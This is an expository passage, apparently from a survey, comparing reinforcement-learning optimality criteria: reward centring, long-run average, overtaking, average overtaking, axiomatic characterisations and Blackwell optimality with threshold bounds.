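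*Reward Centering* proposes subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward before discounting. Naik and colleagues tested this in a queuing problem where an agent uses the number of free servers to decide whether to accept or reject jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8. Over 50 runs, ordinary Q-learning did worse when γ was close to 1, but the centred version did not. At γ = 0.999, the typical size of the learned values was 1,434 without centring and 0.51 with it.

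Centring also protects against a constant added to every reward. In a continuing task, adding a constant c doesn't change which policy has the highest average, but it adds c/(1 − γ) to every discounted value. In a task that ends, shifting the rewards can change the problem. For example, an agent that loses 1 at each step until it reaches a goal should hurry, but after centring every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to hurry.

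### Experiments on continuing tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran a larger test in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They adapted 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games so that time limits no longer ended them. Some robot tasks had no resets, some reset the robot when it was about to fall or had flipped over, and some let the agent choose when to reset. They ran each of four discounted algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) ten times on each robot task, for 3 million steps per run, and judged the results by average reward.

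Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually hurt performance. In the Humanoid walking task with automatic resets, the algorithms' advantage over a random policy fell by 42% to 75%. Adding 100 to every reward did more harm. On the same task, three of the four algorithms scored below the random policy, even after the researchers subtracted the added 100.

Wan and colleagues then tried reward centring in runs of 1 million steps. The table gives the average improvement over the 15 robot tasks, and the same average without Swimmer, a task in which a simulated snake-like robot moves forward:

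| Algorithm | All 15 tasks | Without Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

Almost all of SAC's average improvement came from Swimmer, so 7% is a better guide to how much centring helped it on other problems. With centring, adding a constant to the rewards no longer hurt performance. A larger γ still reduced performance in many cases, but by much less than without centring. In the smaller tests by Naik and colleagues, centring had eliminated this decline.

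In the same study, the choice of task also changed what agents learned to do. SAC's Humanoid policy averaged a reward of 8.01 per step after training on the continuing task and 6.16 after training on a version that ended at each reset. But over 10,000 steps, the first policy needed about 164 resets and the second only 1.4. Each reset subtracted 10 from the reward, which came to only about 0.16 per step for the first policy, so its extra speed outweighed its frequent falls. A designer who wants fewer falls would need to make the reset penalty large enough to outweigh the gain in speed.

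*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) gives another example in which the two measures rank algorithms differently. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a continuing version of SAC had a higher average reward than the ordinary version in most runs of a million steps, but its total reward per episode was much lower, at less than 1,000.

Hisaki and Ono tested an algorithm that maximises the average directly, which Wan and colleagues didn't do. Their paper, *RVI-SAC* (2024), compares an average-reward version of SAC with ordinary SAC on six robot tasks. The average-reward version matched SAC with γ = 0.999 on Swimmer and equalled or beat SAC with γ = 0.99 on the other five. This is good evidence for the practical argument, because a single method did well on tasks that called for different discount factors. Adamczyk and colleagues also found SAC sensitive to the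 discount factor on Swimmer over 30 runs. It did poorly at the usual γ of 0.99 but could solve the task after careful tuning.

Average-reward methods have their own problems with neural networks. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trained an average-reward form of Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout and found that its estimate of the average could diverge. The algorithm corrects this estimate using the gap between its prediction and a target. If it stores predictions in a table, the gap is proportional to the change in the prediction. In a network, one update changes many predictions at once, so that proportionality no longer holds. The resulting errors build up in the estimate of the average, which then affects later targets. Correcting the estimate with the actual change in the predictions, instead of the gap, made it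 much more stable.

### Losses that the average ignores

The standard criticism of the long-run average is that it is unaffected by any finite stretch of losses. A defender can reply that even a million steps are negligible in an endless life. But real agents do stop, and because the average has no time scale, it doesn't show how long an agent must run before a given loss becomes negligible.

The total loss can even be infinite without lowering the long-run average. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step except steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it earns 0. After 10,000 steps it has lost 100 and its average is 0.99. After a million steps it has lost 1,000 and its average is 0.999. The average tends to 1 as the number of steps grows.

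In an MDP, the same weakness appears in transient states. Rewards there don't affect the gain because d(s) = 0, so policies that behave very differently on the way to the same recurrent states can have the same gain. Breaking ties by bias can separate many of these policies.

### A running average that never settles

The average may also fail to exist, as in Hutter's stream of 1s and 0s whose runs keep doubling in length. This table follows its running average:

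| End of run | Steps so far | Total reward | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two 0s | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Four 1s | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| Eight 0s | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| Sixteen 1s | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| Thirty-two 0s | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

Each run is one step longer than everything before it, so it can always move the average by a large amount. The average is exactly 1/3 at the end of every run of 0s, and its values at the ends of the runs of 1s approach 2/3. If the run lengths were 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., each new run would make up a smaller share of the sequence so far, and the average would settle at 1/2.

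A stationary policy in a finite MDP can't produce such swings in its expected rewards. A non-stationary one can, even in a problem with one state and two actions with rewards 0 and 1. Its score then depends on which limit we use. The limit inferior gives 1/3, which is worse than a constant reward of 0.4. The limit superior, the highest level to which the average keeps returning, gives 2/3, which is better.

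Another odd consequence of the limit inferior is that a coin toss between two streams can score higher than either stream. Swapping the 1s and 0s gives a second stream that also scores 1/3. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two streams, its expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so the stream of expected rewards scores 1/2.

### When average and discounted values agree

Hutter also compares the running average with the discounted value of future rewards. At each step k, this value is the weighted average of the rewards from that step on, using weights that never increase and have a finite sum. He proves that if this value and the running average both have limits as k grows, the limits are equal. This holds for every stream of bounded rewards and doesn't require an MDP.

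Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the horizon grows. Hutter measures the horizon here as the total weight from step k onwards divided by the weight of step k. If it grows at least in proportion to k, a limit for the average guarantees a limit for the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to k, a limit for the discounted value guarantees a limit for the average. Under power discounting, the horizon grows in proportion to k, so either both limits exist or neither does.

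The table gives the values of three streams under the average and three of the earlier discounting schemes. Where a value doesn't settle, the table gives the range over which it eventually swings.

| Stream | Average | Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Quadratic | Nearly harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 0.474 to 0.526 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

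With geometric weights the horizon is fixed, so runs eventually become long enough to fill it, and the value swings between 0 and 1. The horizon of nearly harmonic weights grows fast enough to cover more and more runs, even when each run is twice as long as the last.

Hutter's proof for the case where the average converges splits the discount weights into layers, each giving equal weight to all steps from k to some later step j. The total reward over those steps is the total up to j minus the total before k, so the discounted value can be written in terms of running averages. If the horizon is short compared with k, the difference between the two totals is small relative to the totals themselves, and slight changes in the running average can cause large changes in the discounted value. At step 1,000,000 with γ = 0.99, for example, k is 10,000 times the horizon of 100. If the horizon grows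 at least as fast as k, this magnification stays bounded.

The theorem compares two scores for the same stream, so it doesn't imply that the two criteria choose the same policy. In the earlier choice between 1/2 per step forever and 0 for 100 steps followed by 1 per step, both limits are 1/2 for the constant stream and 1 for the delayed stream. But at the first step, an agent with γ = 0.99 still chooses the constant stream.

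## The case for overtaking: comparing running totals

Overtaking avoids the main objections to the average, which ignores finite gains, and to the discounted sum, which favours early dates. Its main weakness is that it leaves some pairs of streams unranked, even in very small MDPs.

### Ramsey's distance from bliss

Overtaking grew out of a question about saving. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation that lasts forever should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments, a practice he called "ethically indefensible". Without discounting, total enjoyment is usually infinite, so Ramsey added up shortfalls instead. He assumed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment, B, that the nation can reach or approach, and called it Bliss. If rₖ is the enjoyment in year k, the best plan minimises

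(B − r₁) + (B − r₂) + (B − r₃) + …

This total is finite if the nation reaches Bliss or approaches it quickly enough. Ramsey, who worked in continuous time, used it to derive the rule that the rate of saving times the value of an extra pound of spending should equal the gap between Bliss and current enjoyment. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Spending the other £200 gives it 3 units of enjoyment, 5 short of a Bliss of 8. An extra pound is worth about 1/60 of a unit at that level of spending, and 300 × 1/60 = 5.

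Ramsey conceded that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest. He had assumed that nothing would ever destroy the savings, and he named wars and earthquakes as his most serious omission.

If two plans both have finite shortfalls, the difference between their running totals converges to the difference between their shortfalls, so overtaking ranks them as Ramsey's criterion does. Overtaking can also compare plans whose shortfalls are infinite. With B = 3, constant rewards of 1 and 2 both have infinite shortfalls, but the second plan leads by n after n steps. The versions that von Weizsäcker and Gale published in the 1960s compare plans directly with each other, so they do not require Bliss.

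### The case for comparing totals

Suppose we swap an agent's rewards at steps 3 and 300. The running total changes between steps 3 and 299 but is unchanged from step 300 onwards, so overtaking treats the two streams as equal. Economists call this property anonymity, because they usually think of each date as a different generation. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) credits Peter Diamond with turning Ramsey's idea into this axiom in 1965. The long-run average also has this property but, unlike overtaking, does not count every finite gain.

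Overtaking also suits an agent that will stop at an unknown but distant date. If one stream's lead eventually stays above some positive amount, that stream has the higher total at every late enough stopping date. A designer who discounts for the risk of stopping has to estimate the probability of stopping at each step, but one who uses overtaking only has to assume that the agent will stop late enough.

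The argument compares two fixed policies, however, so an overtaking optimal policy need not be the best one for a known stopping date. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, give an example in which an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or leave for a single reward of 1 and then lose 3 at every later step. Staying forever is overtaking optimal. But if the agent knew that step T was its last, it would do better to leave at step T and collect the 1, whatever T is.

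The choice between von Weizsäcker's and Gale's versions can matter when an agent is trying to reach a goal. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 1/2 at each step and another with probability 1/3. Both eventually succeed with probability 1. By step 5 their chances of having succeeded are about 97% and 87%, and the first policy stays ahead at every later step, but its lead shrinks towards zero. The policies tie under Gale's version, but von Weizsäcker's ranks the faster one higher. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) uses a strict comparison of this kind to choose among policies with the same chance of eventual success.

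### A choice that overtaking can't rank

Consider an MDP with a starting state and two other states, X and Y. From X the agent always moves to Y for a reward of 0, and from Y it always moves to X for a reward of 2. The agent has a choice only at the start, where action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to X, and action B gives a reward of 0 and leads to Y. The reward streams are 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … for A and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … for B.

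| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Running total, B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A's lead | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of A's lead so far | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

A's lead over B alternates between 1 and −1 forever, and so does B's lead over A. Both leads have a limit inferior of −1, so neither action is at least as good as the other. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if the agent picks A with probability p, its expected lead over B alternates between p and −p. This MDP therefore has no overtaking optimal policy.

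Jonsson uses nearly the same example and shows that the problem doesn't depend on exact numbers. If A's first reward is a instead of 1, its lead alternates between a and a − 2, so overtaking can't rank the two actions for any a between 0 and 2.

An agent that chooses freely between unranked options can lose reward. Suppose it has the version of A with a first reward of 1.5. It swaps this for B, because neither is better, and then swaps B for the version of A with a first reward of 1.4. It now has 0.1 less reward than it started with. The agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, but then its choices depend on past offers as well as on the streams available now.

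### Averaging the lead

Arthur Veinott proposed a repair in 1966, which averages the leads instead of looking at their lowest recurring level. Let Lₙ be the lead of stream u over stream v after n steps. Under average overtaking, u is at least as good as v if

lim inf of (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)/n ≥ 0, as n → ∞

This differs from the long-run average because it averages running totals rather than rewards. A single extra reward of 1 at the start gives a lead of 1 at every step, so the average lead is 1 and the gain counts. In the alternating MDP, the average lead tends to 0, so A and B tie. With a first reward of a, A's average lead is a − 1, so A is better if a is above 1 and B if a is below 1.

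Average overtaking uses the average of the first n leads, which is also the expected lead if the agent stops at a step chosen uniformly at random from 1 to n. For large n, the agent is about equally likely to stop at an odd or an even step, so A's advantage at odd steps cancels B's at even ones.

Discounting corresponds to a constant chance of stopping, which makes early dates slightly more likely. If the agent continues with probability γ after each step, it stops on an odd step with probability 1/(1 + γ) and on an even step with probability γ/(1 + γ). A's expected lead is then

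(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

This is also the difference between the two discounted totals before normalising. It is 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. A discounting agent always chooses A because the difference is positive for every γ below 1, although it becomes very small as γ approaches 1.

Under 0-discount optimality, u is at least as good as v if the limit inferior of this difference is at least zero as γ approaches 1. This criterion is one of a sequence of increasingly strict criteria based on discounting. In the alternating MDP the limit is 0, so A and B tie again. Jonsson notes that the same policies are optimal under average overtaking and 0-discount optimality in every finite MDP. Veinott had conjectured that some stationary policy is always optimal under average overtaking, and Denardo and Miller proved this for finite MDPs in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming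 with no Discounting* (1968).

Average overtaking fills gaps in the original criterion, but it can also erase a preference. Jonsson and Voorneveld give the example of a stream with a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise. At each of those steps, its running total is 1 ahead of a copy delayed by one step, and at all other steps the totals are equal. Overtaking ranks the original stream strictly higher because it is never behind and keeps getting ahead. But it is ahead so rarely that its average lead tends to 0, so average overtaking ranks the two equally. A stationary policy in a finite MDP can't produce a stream like this, because its expected rewards always approach a repeating pattern.

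### When an overtaking optimum exists

The alternating example depends on a cycle, and overtaking works better in MDPs without one. In a finite MDP where no policy leads to a cycle, the lead of one stationary policy over another with the same gain converges to a fixed number, so Gale's version can rank them.

An MDP without cycles can still lack an overtaking optimal policy when non-stationary policies are allowed. *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (Nowak and Vega-Amaya, 1999) describes such an MDP, constructed by Brown in 1965, in which one stationary policy is better than all the other stationary ones. Nowak and Vega-Amaya found another MDP without cycles that has no best policy even among the stationary ones under a strong form of the criterion.

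Schochetman and Smith (2004), in *Optimality Criteria for Deterministic Discrete Time Infinite Horizon Optimization*, prove that an overtaking optimum exists for deterministic cost-minimisation problems under two main conditions. The cost per step must shrink towards zero, although the total may still be infinite, and the agent must be able to get from any state onto any other feasible path within a bounded number of steps.

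Their proof starts with a plan that reaches each state along its path at the lowest possible total cost. Suppose a rival plan has a lower running cost at some late step. The agent could follow the rival up to that step and then switch to the original path. Switching takes a bounded number of steps, and by then each step's cost is close to zero. If the rival's advantage were larger than the switching cost, the agent would reach a later state on the original path at a lower total cost than the original plan, which contradicts how that plan was chosen. The rival's advantage must therefore shrink to zero or below. The alternating MDP meets neither condition, because its rewards don't shrink and an agent that chose A can never switch to B's timing.

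*Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* gives conditions for MDPs with finitely many states and also compares individual runs instead of expected rewards. Individual runs can be much harder to rank. If two policies each earn a reward of 0 or 1 at every step from independent coin tosses, their expected rewards are identical, but the difference between their running totals in an actual run is a random walk that keeps crossing zero.

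Under a weaker criterion, a policy is weakly overtaking optimal if, against every rival, the limit superior of its lead is at least zero. It may fall behind repeatedly as long as it keeps catching up. Both actions in the alternating MDP meet this criterion. Schochetman and Smith credit the idea to William Brock's 1970 work on economic growth. Flesch and colleagues study a similar criterion, under which a policy fails only if some rival is strictly ahead at every step from some point on. They prove that every finite MDP without chance has a stationary policy that passes, but that an MDP with chance may have none.

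Their criterion can also be too lenient. Suppose an agent can either earn 0 forever or repeat a cycle of gaining 1 and losing 1. The cycle's running total is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is never below 0 and is above it at every odd step. Earning 0 forever still passes because the two totals are equal at every even step. Gale's version ranks the cycle strictly higher.

### Jonsson's axioms

Average overtaking gives an answer where overtaking doesn't, but averaging the leads could be just one of many ways to fill the gap. Jonsson tests this with five axioms for a ranking of streams:

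1. A stream that is never worse than another and is better at some step is strictly better.
2. Swapping two rewards in a stream makes no difference.
3. Suppose we cut two streams off after n steps and fill the rest with zeros. If the first is strictly better for every large enough n, the full first stream is at least as good as the second.
4. Putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking.
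5. Adding the same stream to both doesn't change their ranking.

Overtaking, average overtaking and 0-discount optimality satisfy all five. The long-run average fails the first, and the discounted sum fails only the second. Blackwell's comparison also fails the second, since 1, 0, 0, … has a higher discounted score than 0, 1, 0, … at every γ between 0 and 1.

Jonsson proves that if a ranking satisfies the five axioms and has a best policy among the stationary ones, that policy is also best among them under average overtaking. The converse fails because overtaking satisfies the axioms but has no best policy in the alternating MDP. A sixth axiom, completeness, separates the two criteria by requiring the ranking to compare every pair of streams that stationary policies can produce.

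In the alternating MDP, a ranking that compares A and B at all, as completeness requires, must treat them as equal. Adding 1 to the first reward of both streams turns A into u = 2, 0, 2, 0, … and B into (1, u), which is u with a 1 in front. By axiom 5, A and B rank in the same way as u and (1, u). If (1, u) were better than u, then by axiom 4 (1, 1, u) would be better than (1, u), and so better than u. But (1, 1, u) is 1, 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, which is u with one unit of reward moved from step 1 to step 2, so the two are equally good by axioms 2 and 5. This is a contradiction, and the same reasoning rules out u being better than (1, u).

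A seventh axiom, continuity, settles the remaining ties. It requires u to be at least as good as v if raising u's first reward by any positive amount, however small, would make it so. This rules out von Weizsäcker's strict preference for a lead that shrinks to zero. On streams from stationary policies, only average overtaking satisfies all seven axioms, and it coincides there with 0-discount optimality.

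Jonsson also gives a shorter list, made up of axioms 1 and 5 and the compensation principle that he introduced with Voorneveld. Under this principle, if a stream has a long-run average, delaying it by one step and filling the gap with that average leaves it exactly as good. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is as good as 1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Overtaking satisfies axioms 1 and 5 but not this principle, so the principle rules out overtaking, as completeness did in the longer list. Under overtaking, no reward in the gap exactly makes up for the delay in this example, because every reward strictly between 0 and 1 leaves the two streams unranked.

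Someone who prefers plain overtaking can therefore reject both completeness and the compensation principle. They can coherently say that A and B have no ranking, because the comparison depends on whether the agent stops on an odd or an even step. But the agent still has to choose, and average overtaking lets it choose without favouring early dates.

### The limits of complete rankings

Completeness is possible for streams from stationary policies in finite MDPs, but much harder for all streams. In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) summarise three results on what goes wrong when a complete and transitive ranking must also satisfy axioms 1 and 2.

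Diamond proved in 1965 that such a ranking can't be continuous, so a tiny change to every reward can reverse a preference. Overtaking has such a jump in the earlier example, which trades 1 unit of reward now for a small gain at every later step. Axiom 5 shows why every ranking of this kind must have this jump. If the gain is 0.1 per step, moving ten of those gains to the first step cancels the loss and leaves 0.1 per step from step 12 onwards, which is better than zero reward at every step. The same argument works for any positive gain, however small.

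Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can represent such a ranking, even if every reward is 0 or 1. To see why, list all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. For each number x between 0 and 1, let the stream L(x) have reward 1 at step k if qₖ is below x, and 0 otherwise. Let H(x) be the same stream with one 0 changed to 1. By axiom 1, H(x) must score higher than L(x).

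If y is larger than x, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so L(y) has a 1 at infinitely many steps where L(x) has a 0. By axiom 2, we can move the extra 1 in H(x) to one of those steps without changing its score. L(y) is then never worse than H(x) and is often better, so it must score higher. Each x therefore has its own gap between the scores of L(x) and H(x), and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, but there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such score can exist.

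Weakening axiom 1 makes a score possible only if the axiom is weakened a great deal. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reports that a score is still impossible if the axiom requires a strict preference only for improvements at infinitely many steps. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require a strict preference only when one stream is never worse and is better at all but finitely many steps. They prove that a score then exists exactly when the set of possible rewards has no subset ordered like the integers, with no lowest or highest member. A score therefore exists for any finite set of rewards, but not for the full range from 0 to 1.

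Their score ranks streams by how rarely the lowest reward occurs, then the second lowest, and so on, stopping at the first reward that occurs infinitely often. It scores 2, 1, 2, 1, … the same as 1, 1, 1, 1, …, because the lowest reward occurs infinitely often in both. An agent that switched from the second stream to the first would raise its long-run average from 1 to 1.5 without improving its score.

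The third result is that a complete ranking exists, but no one can explicitly describe one, in a sense that *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) makes precise. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that one exists, by taking the comparisons that follow directly from axioms 1 and 2 and applying a theorem that extends any such partial ranking to a complete one. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. Zame and Luc Lauwers proved independently that the usual weaker axioms can't replace it. Zame also pointed out that the results apply to a perfectly patient agent as well as to a society.

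Zame also claimed, incorrectly, that any ranking unaffected by swapping dates leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict preference. Greinecker and Nielsen slightly modified Svensson's construction and obtained a complete ranking of this kind with a strict preference between almost all pairs. The error doesn't affect Zame's other theorems, so no one can program an agent to follow such a ranking.

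Any criterion that can be written down and satisfies axioms 1 and 2 must therefore leave some streams unranked. Jonsson and Voorneveld give an example for 0-discount optimality. One stream gains 1 at steps 4, 12, 48, 240 and so on, and loses 1 at steps 6, 24, 120, 720 and so on. The other has a single reward of r at the first step. The first stream's running total switches between 0 and 1 at longer and longer intervals. The average of this total eventually swings between 1/2 and 1, and the stream's discounted total swings between 3/4 and 1 as γ approaches 1. If r is 0.7, 0-discount optimality ranks the first stream higher, but average overtaking gives no ranking. If r is 0.9, neither criterion ranks the two streams.

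## The case for Blackwell optimality: best for every discount factor near one

In the alternating MDP of the previous section, Blackwell optimality favours A, because A's discounted total is higher at every γ below 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a stationary Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal, from every starting state, for all discount factors above some threshold.

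The theorem also covers non-stationary policies. Like overtaking, Blackwell's comparison can't rank every pair of streams. For example, it can't rank the earlier stream whose discounted total swings between 3/4 and 1 against a single reward of 0.9. But in a finite MDP, a Blackwell optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy, including any that produce streams like that one.

Blackwell optimality is attractive mainly because no one has to choose a discount factor. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025), in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, recommend it when the discount factor is unknown, ill-defined or likely to change. A Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest possible gain from every state, even if the MDP lacks the single recurrent group that many average-reward methods assume.

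### Why such a policy exists

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) outlines the usual proof before extending the idea to agents that care about risk. The proof combines two facts. The first is that a finite MDP has only finitely many stationary policies that don't randomise (eight, for example, if there are three states with two actions each). For any given γ, at least one of these policies is optimal from every state.

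The other fact is that each such policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For example, a policy that repeats the rewards 3, 0, 0 has the value 3/(1 − γ³). In general, a policy's values in n states satisfy n linear equations, and Cramer's rule, which solves such equations with determinants, gives each value as a ratio of polynomials.

The difference between two policies' values is then also a ratio of polynomials in γ. Unless it is zero everywhere, it can cross zero only finitely many times. There are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states, so there is a last crossing below γ = 1. Between that crossing and 1, the ranking of policies in each state stays the same, so a policy that is best at one γ in this range is best at every γ in it.

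Below the threshold, the best policy can change several times. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood with showing in 1966 that the discount factors divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The same policy can be best on several separate intervals. Suppose an agent can decline a project and get nothing, or accept it and receive 4, then −13, then 10. Accepting is worth

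4 − 13γ + 10γ²

This is 1.0 at γ = 0.3, −0.2 at γ = 0.6 and 0.4 at γ = 0.9. Accepting is best when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8, so it is Blackwell optimal with a threshold of 0.8. An agent with γ = 0.3 makes the Blackwell optimal choice by luck, and raising its discount factor to 0.6 would make it choose wrongly.

### Splitting a discounted value into gain, bias and a remainder

The previous section on the average used the fact that discounted values are close to g/(1 − γ) plus a relative value. We can now derive this and find out what is left over. Take a stationary policy with gain g. Its bias b(s) is the relative value from the earlier equation, b(s) = r(s) − g + expected b(next state), with the free constant set so that the long-run average of b under the policy is zero. Let E(s) be whatever remains of the discounted value after we take out the gain and the bias:

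V(s) = g/(1 − γ) + b(s) + E(s)

If we put this into the equation V(s) = r(s) + γ × expected V(next state) and use the equation for b to cancel terms, we get

E(s) = −(1 − γ) × expected b(next state) + γ × expected E(next state)

This has the same form as the equation for V, with −(1 − γ) times the expected next bias in place of the reward. So E(s) is −(1 − γ) times the discounted total of the biases of the states the agent will visit. These biases approach a repeating pattern that averages to zero, so their discounted total stays bounded as γ approaches 1. Since the factor (1 − γ) goes to zero, E(s) does too. In the three-state cycle with γ = 0.99, the value of state A is 101.0067, which is 100 from the gain, 1 from the bias and a remainder of 0.0067. The same steps work if the gain depends on the state, because the expected gain doesn't change from one step to the next.

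We can expand the remainder in the same way, since it is itself a discounted total. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define each further term by replacing every reward with minus the previous bias and taking the bias of the result. The full series is tidiest in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which falls to zero as γ rises to 1:

γV(s) = g/ρ + b(s) + ρy₁(s) + ρ²y₂(s) + …

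It holds for all γ close enough to 1. When ρ is small, each term is negligible next to the one before it, so the first term on which two policies differ determines which has the higher value.

### Veinott's ladder

In 1969 Veinott turned this series into a ladder of criteria. We compare gains first, then biases among the policies with the best gain, then y₁ among those that remain, and so on. Formally, a policy is n-discount optimal if, against every rival and from every state,

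lim inf of (1 − γ)^(−n) × (its discounted value − the rival's) ≥ 0, as γ → 1

A policy is n-discount optimal for n = −1 if it has the highest gain, and the case n = 0 is the 0-discount optimality of the previous section. A policy that is n-discount optimal for every n is Blackwell optimal.

The ladder of criteria ends at a finite n because the number of states limits the degrees of the polynomials. If enough terms match for two policies, all of them do. Veinott showed that n can stop at the number of states, and Allamigeon and colleagues showed that it can stop at two fewer. When the MDP is deterministic and the range of rewards is fixed, they show that n only has to grow with the square root of the number of states.

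Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan give a small example in which gain and bias are not enough. Three policies earn rewards on the first two steps and nothing afterwards:

| Rewards | Gain | Bias | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, then 0 forever | 0 | 5 | 5γ |
| 5, 5, then 0 forever | 0 | 10 | 5 + 5γ |
| 10, 0, then 0 forever | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Bias rules out the policy that earns only 5 in total but gives the other two the same score. The policy that collects all 10 at once has a discounted total 5(1 − γ) higher than the one that collects 5 twice. This difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1 but is positive for every γ below 1, so only the policy that collects all 10 at once is Blackwell optimal. Overtaking and average overtaking treat 5, 5 and 10, 0 as equal because their totals are the same from the second step on.

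A Blackwell optimal agent still prefers early rewards, but only as a tie-breaker, so it never gives up any gain or bias to get a reward sooner. Someone who agrees with Ramsey that dates shouldn't matter can object to this preference in principle, but designers often want an agent to finish early when it loses nothing by doing so. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies discounting to language models, proves that when the only reward is for a correct final result, every Blackwell optimal policy takes a shortest path to it.

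### A choice that jumps

Suppose option A pays 5 and then 1 forever, and option B pays 0, then 6 + e, then 1 forever. The two differ only on the first two steps, so B's discounted total exceeds A's by

−5 + (5 + e)γ

For positive e, B is better whenever γ is above 5/(5 + e). Both options have a gain of 1. A's bias is 4, since its first reward is 4 above the gain, and B's is −1 + 5 + e = 4 + e.

| e | Bias of A | Bias of B | Blackwell optimal | Threshold | Effective horizon at the threshold |
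|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | B | 0.833 | 4 steps |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 | B | 0.980 | 35 steps |
| 0.01 | 4 | 4.01 | B | 0.9980 | 347 steps |
| 0.001 | 4 | 4.001 | B | 0.99980 | 3,466 steps |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | A | A is best for every γ | – |

As e shrinks, B remains Blackwell optimal but the threshold approaches 1. At e = 0 the biases tie, the difference becomes −5(1 − γ), and A becomes Blackwell optimal instead. No single discount factor is therefore high enough for all problems, because for any fixed γ some positive e puts the threshold above it. For example, if γ = 0.999, e = 0.004 puts the threshold at about 0.9992.

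A high threshold shows that the right choice is hard to find by discounting, but not how much reward an agent loses by using too low a discount factor. An agent that picks A when e is 0.001 ends up with 0.001 less reward in total, however long it runs. In the earlier trade of 1 unit now for c at every later step, the threshold is 1/(1 + c), and an agent that wrongly refuses loses another c at every later step. Either problem could have a threshold of 0.999.

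Boone and Tuynman use a similar example, in which two policies' gains differ by an unknown amount near zero. They point out that no statistical test can establish an exact tie, which makes Blackwell optimal policies hard to identify from data.

### Bounds on the threshold

If we knew an upper bound on the threshold, we could find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving one discounted problem with a γ above that bound. Grand-Clément and Petrik proposed this in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) and derived such a bound.

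Any such bound needs a limit on how finely the data can vary, because otherwise e could be arbitrarily small. It is enough to assume that the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that the transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. Rewards with decimals can be scaled up to whole numbers, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which choice is best. At e = 0.1, for example, scaling turns the A/B problem into a choice between 50, 10, 10, … and 0, 61, 10, 10, ….

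The 2023 bound is very loose. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan applied it to a deterministic six-state MDP whose true threshold is about 0.854. The bound guarantees only that the threshold is below 1 − 1/(2.19 × 10⁶⁶).

Allamigeon and colleagues have since improved on it greatly. In terms of the interest rate, they prove that the threshold satisfies

ρ ≥ 1/(4WM^(n−1)C)

where n is the number of states and C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding down. The six-state example has rewards of up to 9 and no chance, so W = 9, M = 1 and C = 35. The bound is then ρ ≥ 1/1,260, which means that any γ above 0.9992 is high enough. For the A/B problem with e = 0.1, which needs three states, it gives 0.9993 against a true threshold of 0.980. Standard software can easily solve problems at these discount factors.

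Much of the improvement comes from comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because any policy that isn't optimal for a given γ can be improved by changing its action in just one state. For each such pair, the difference in value has the same sign as a polynomial in ρ with integer coefficients of absolute value at most H = 2WM^(n−1)C, and the threshold is a root of one of these polynomials.

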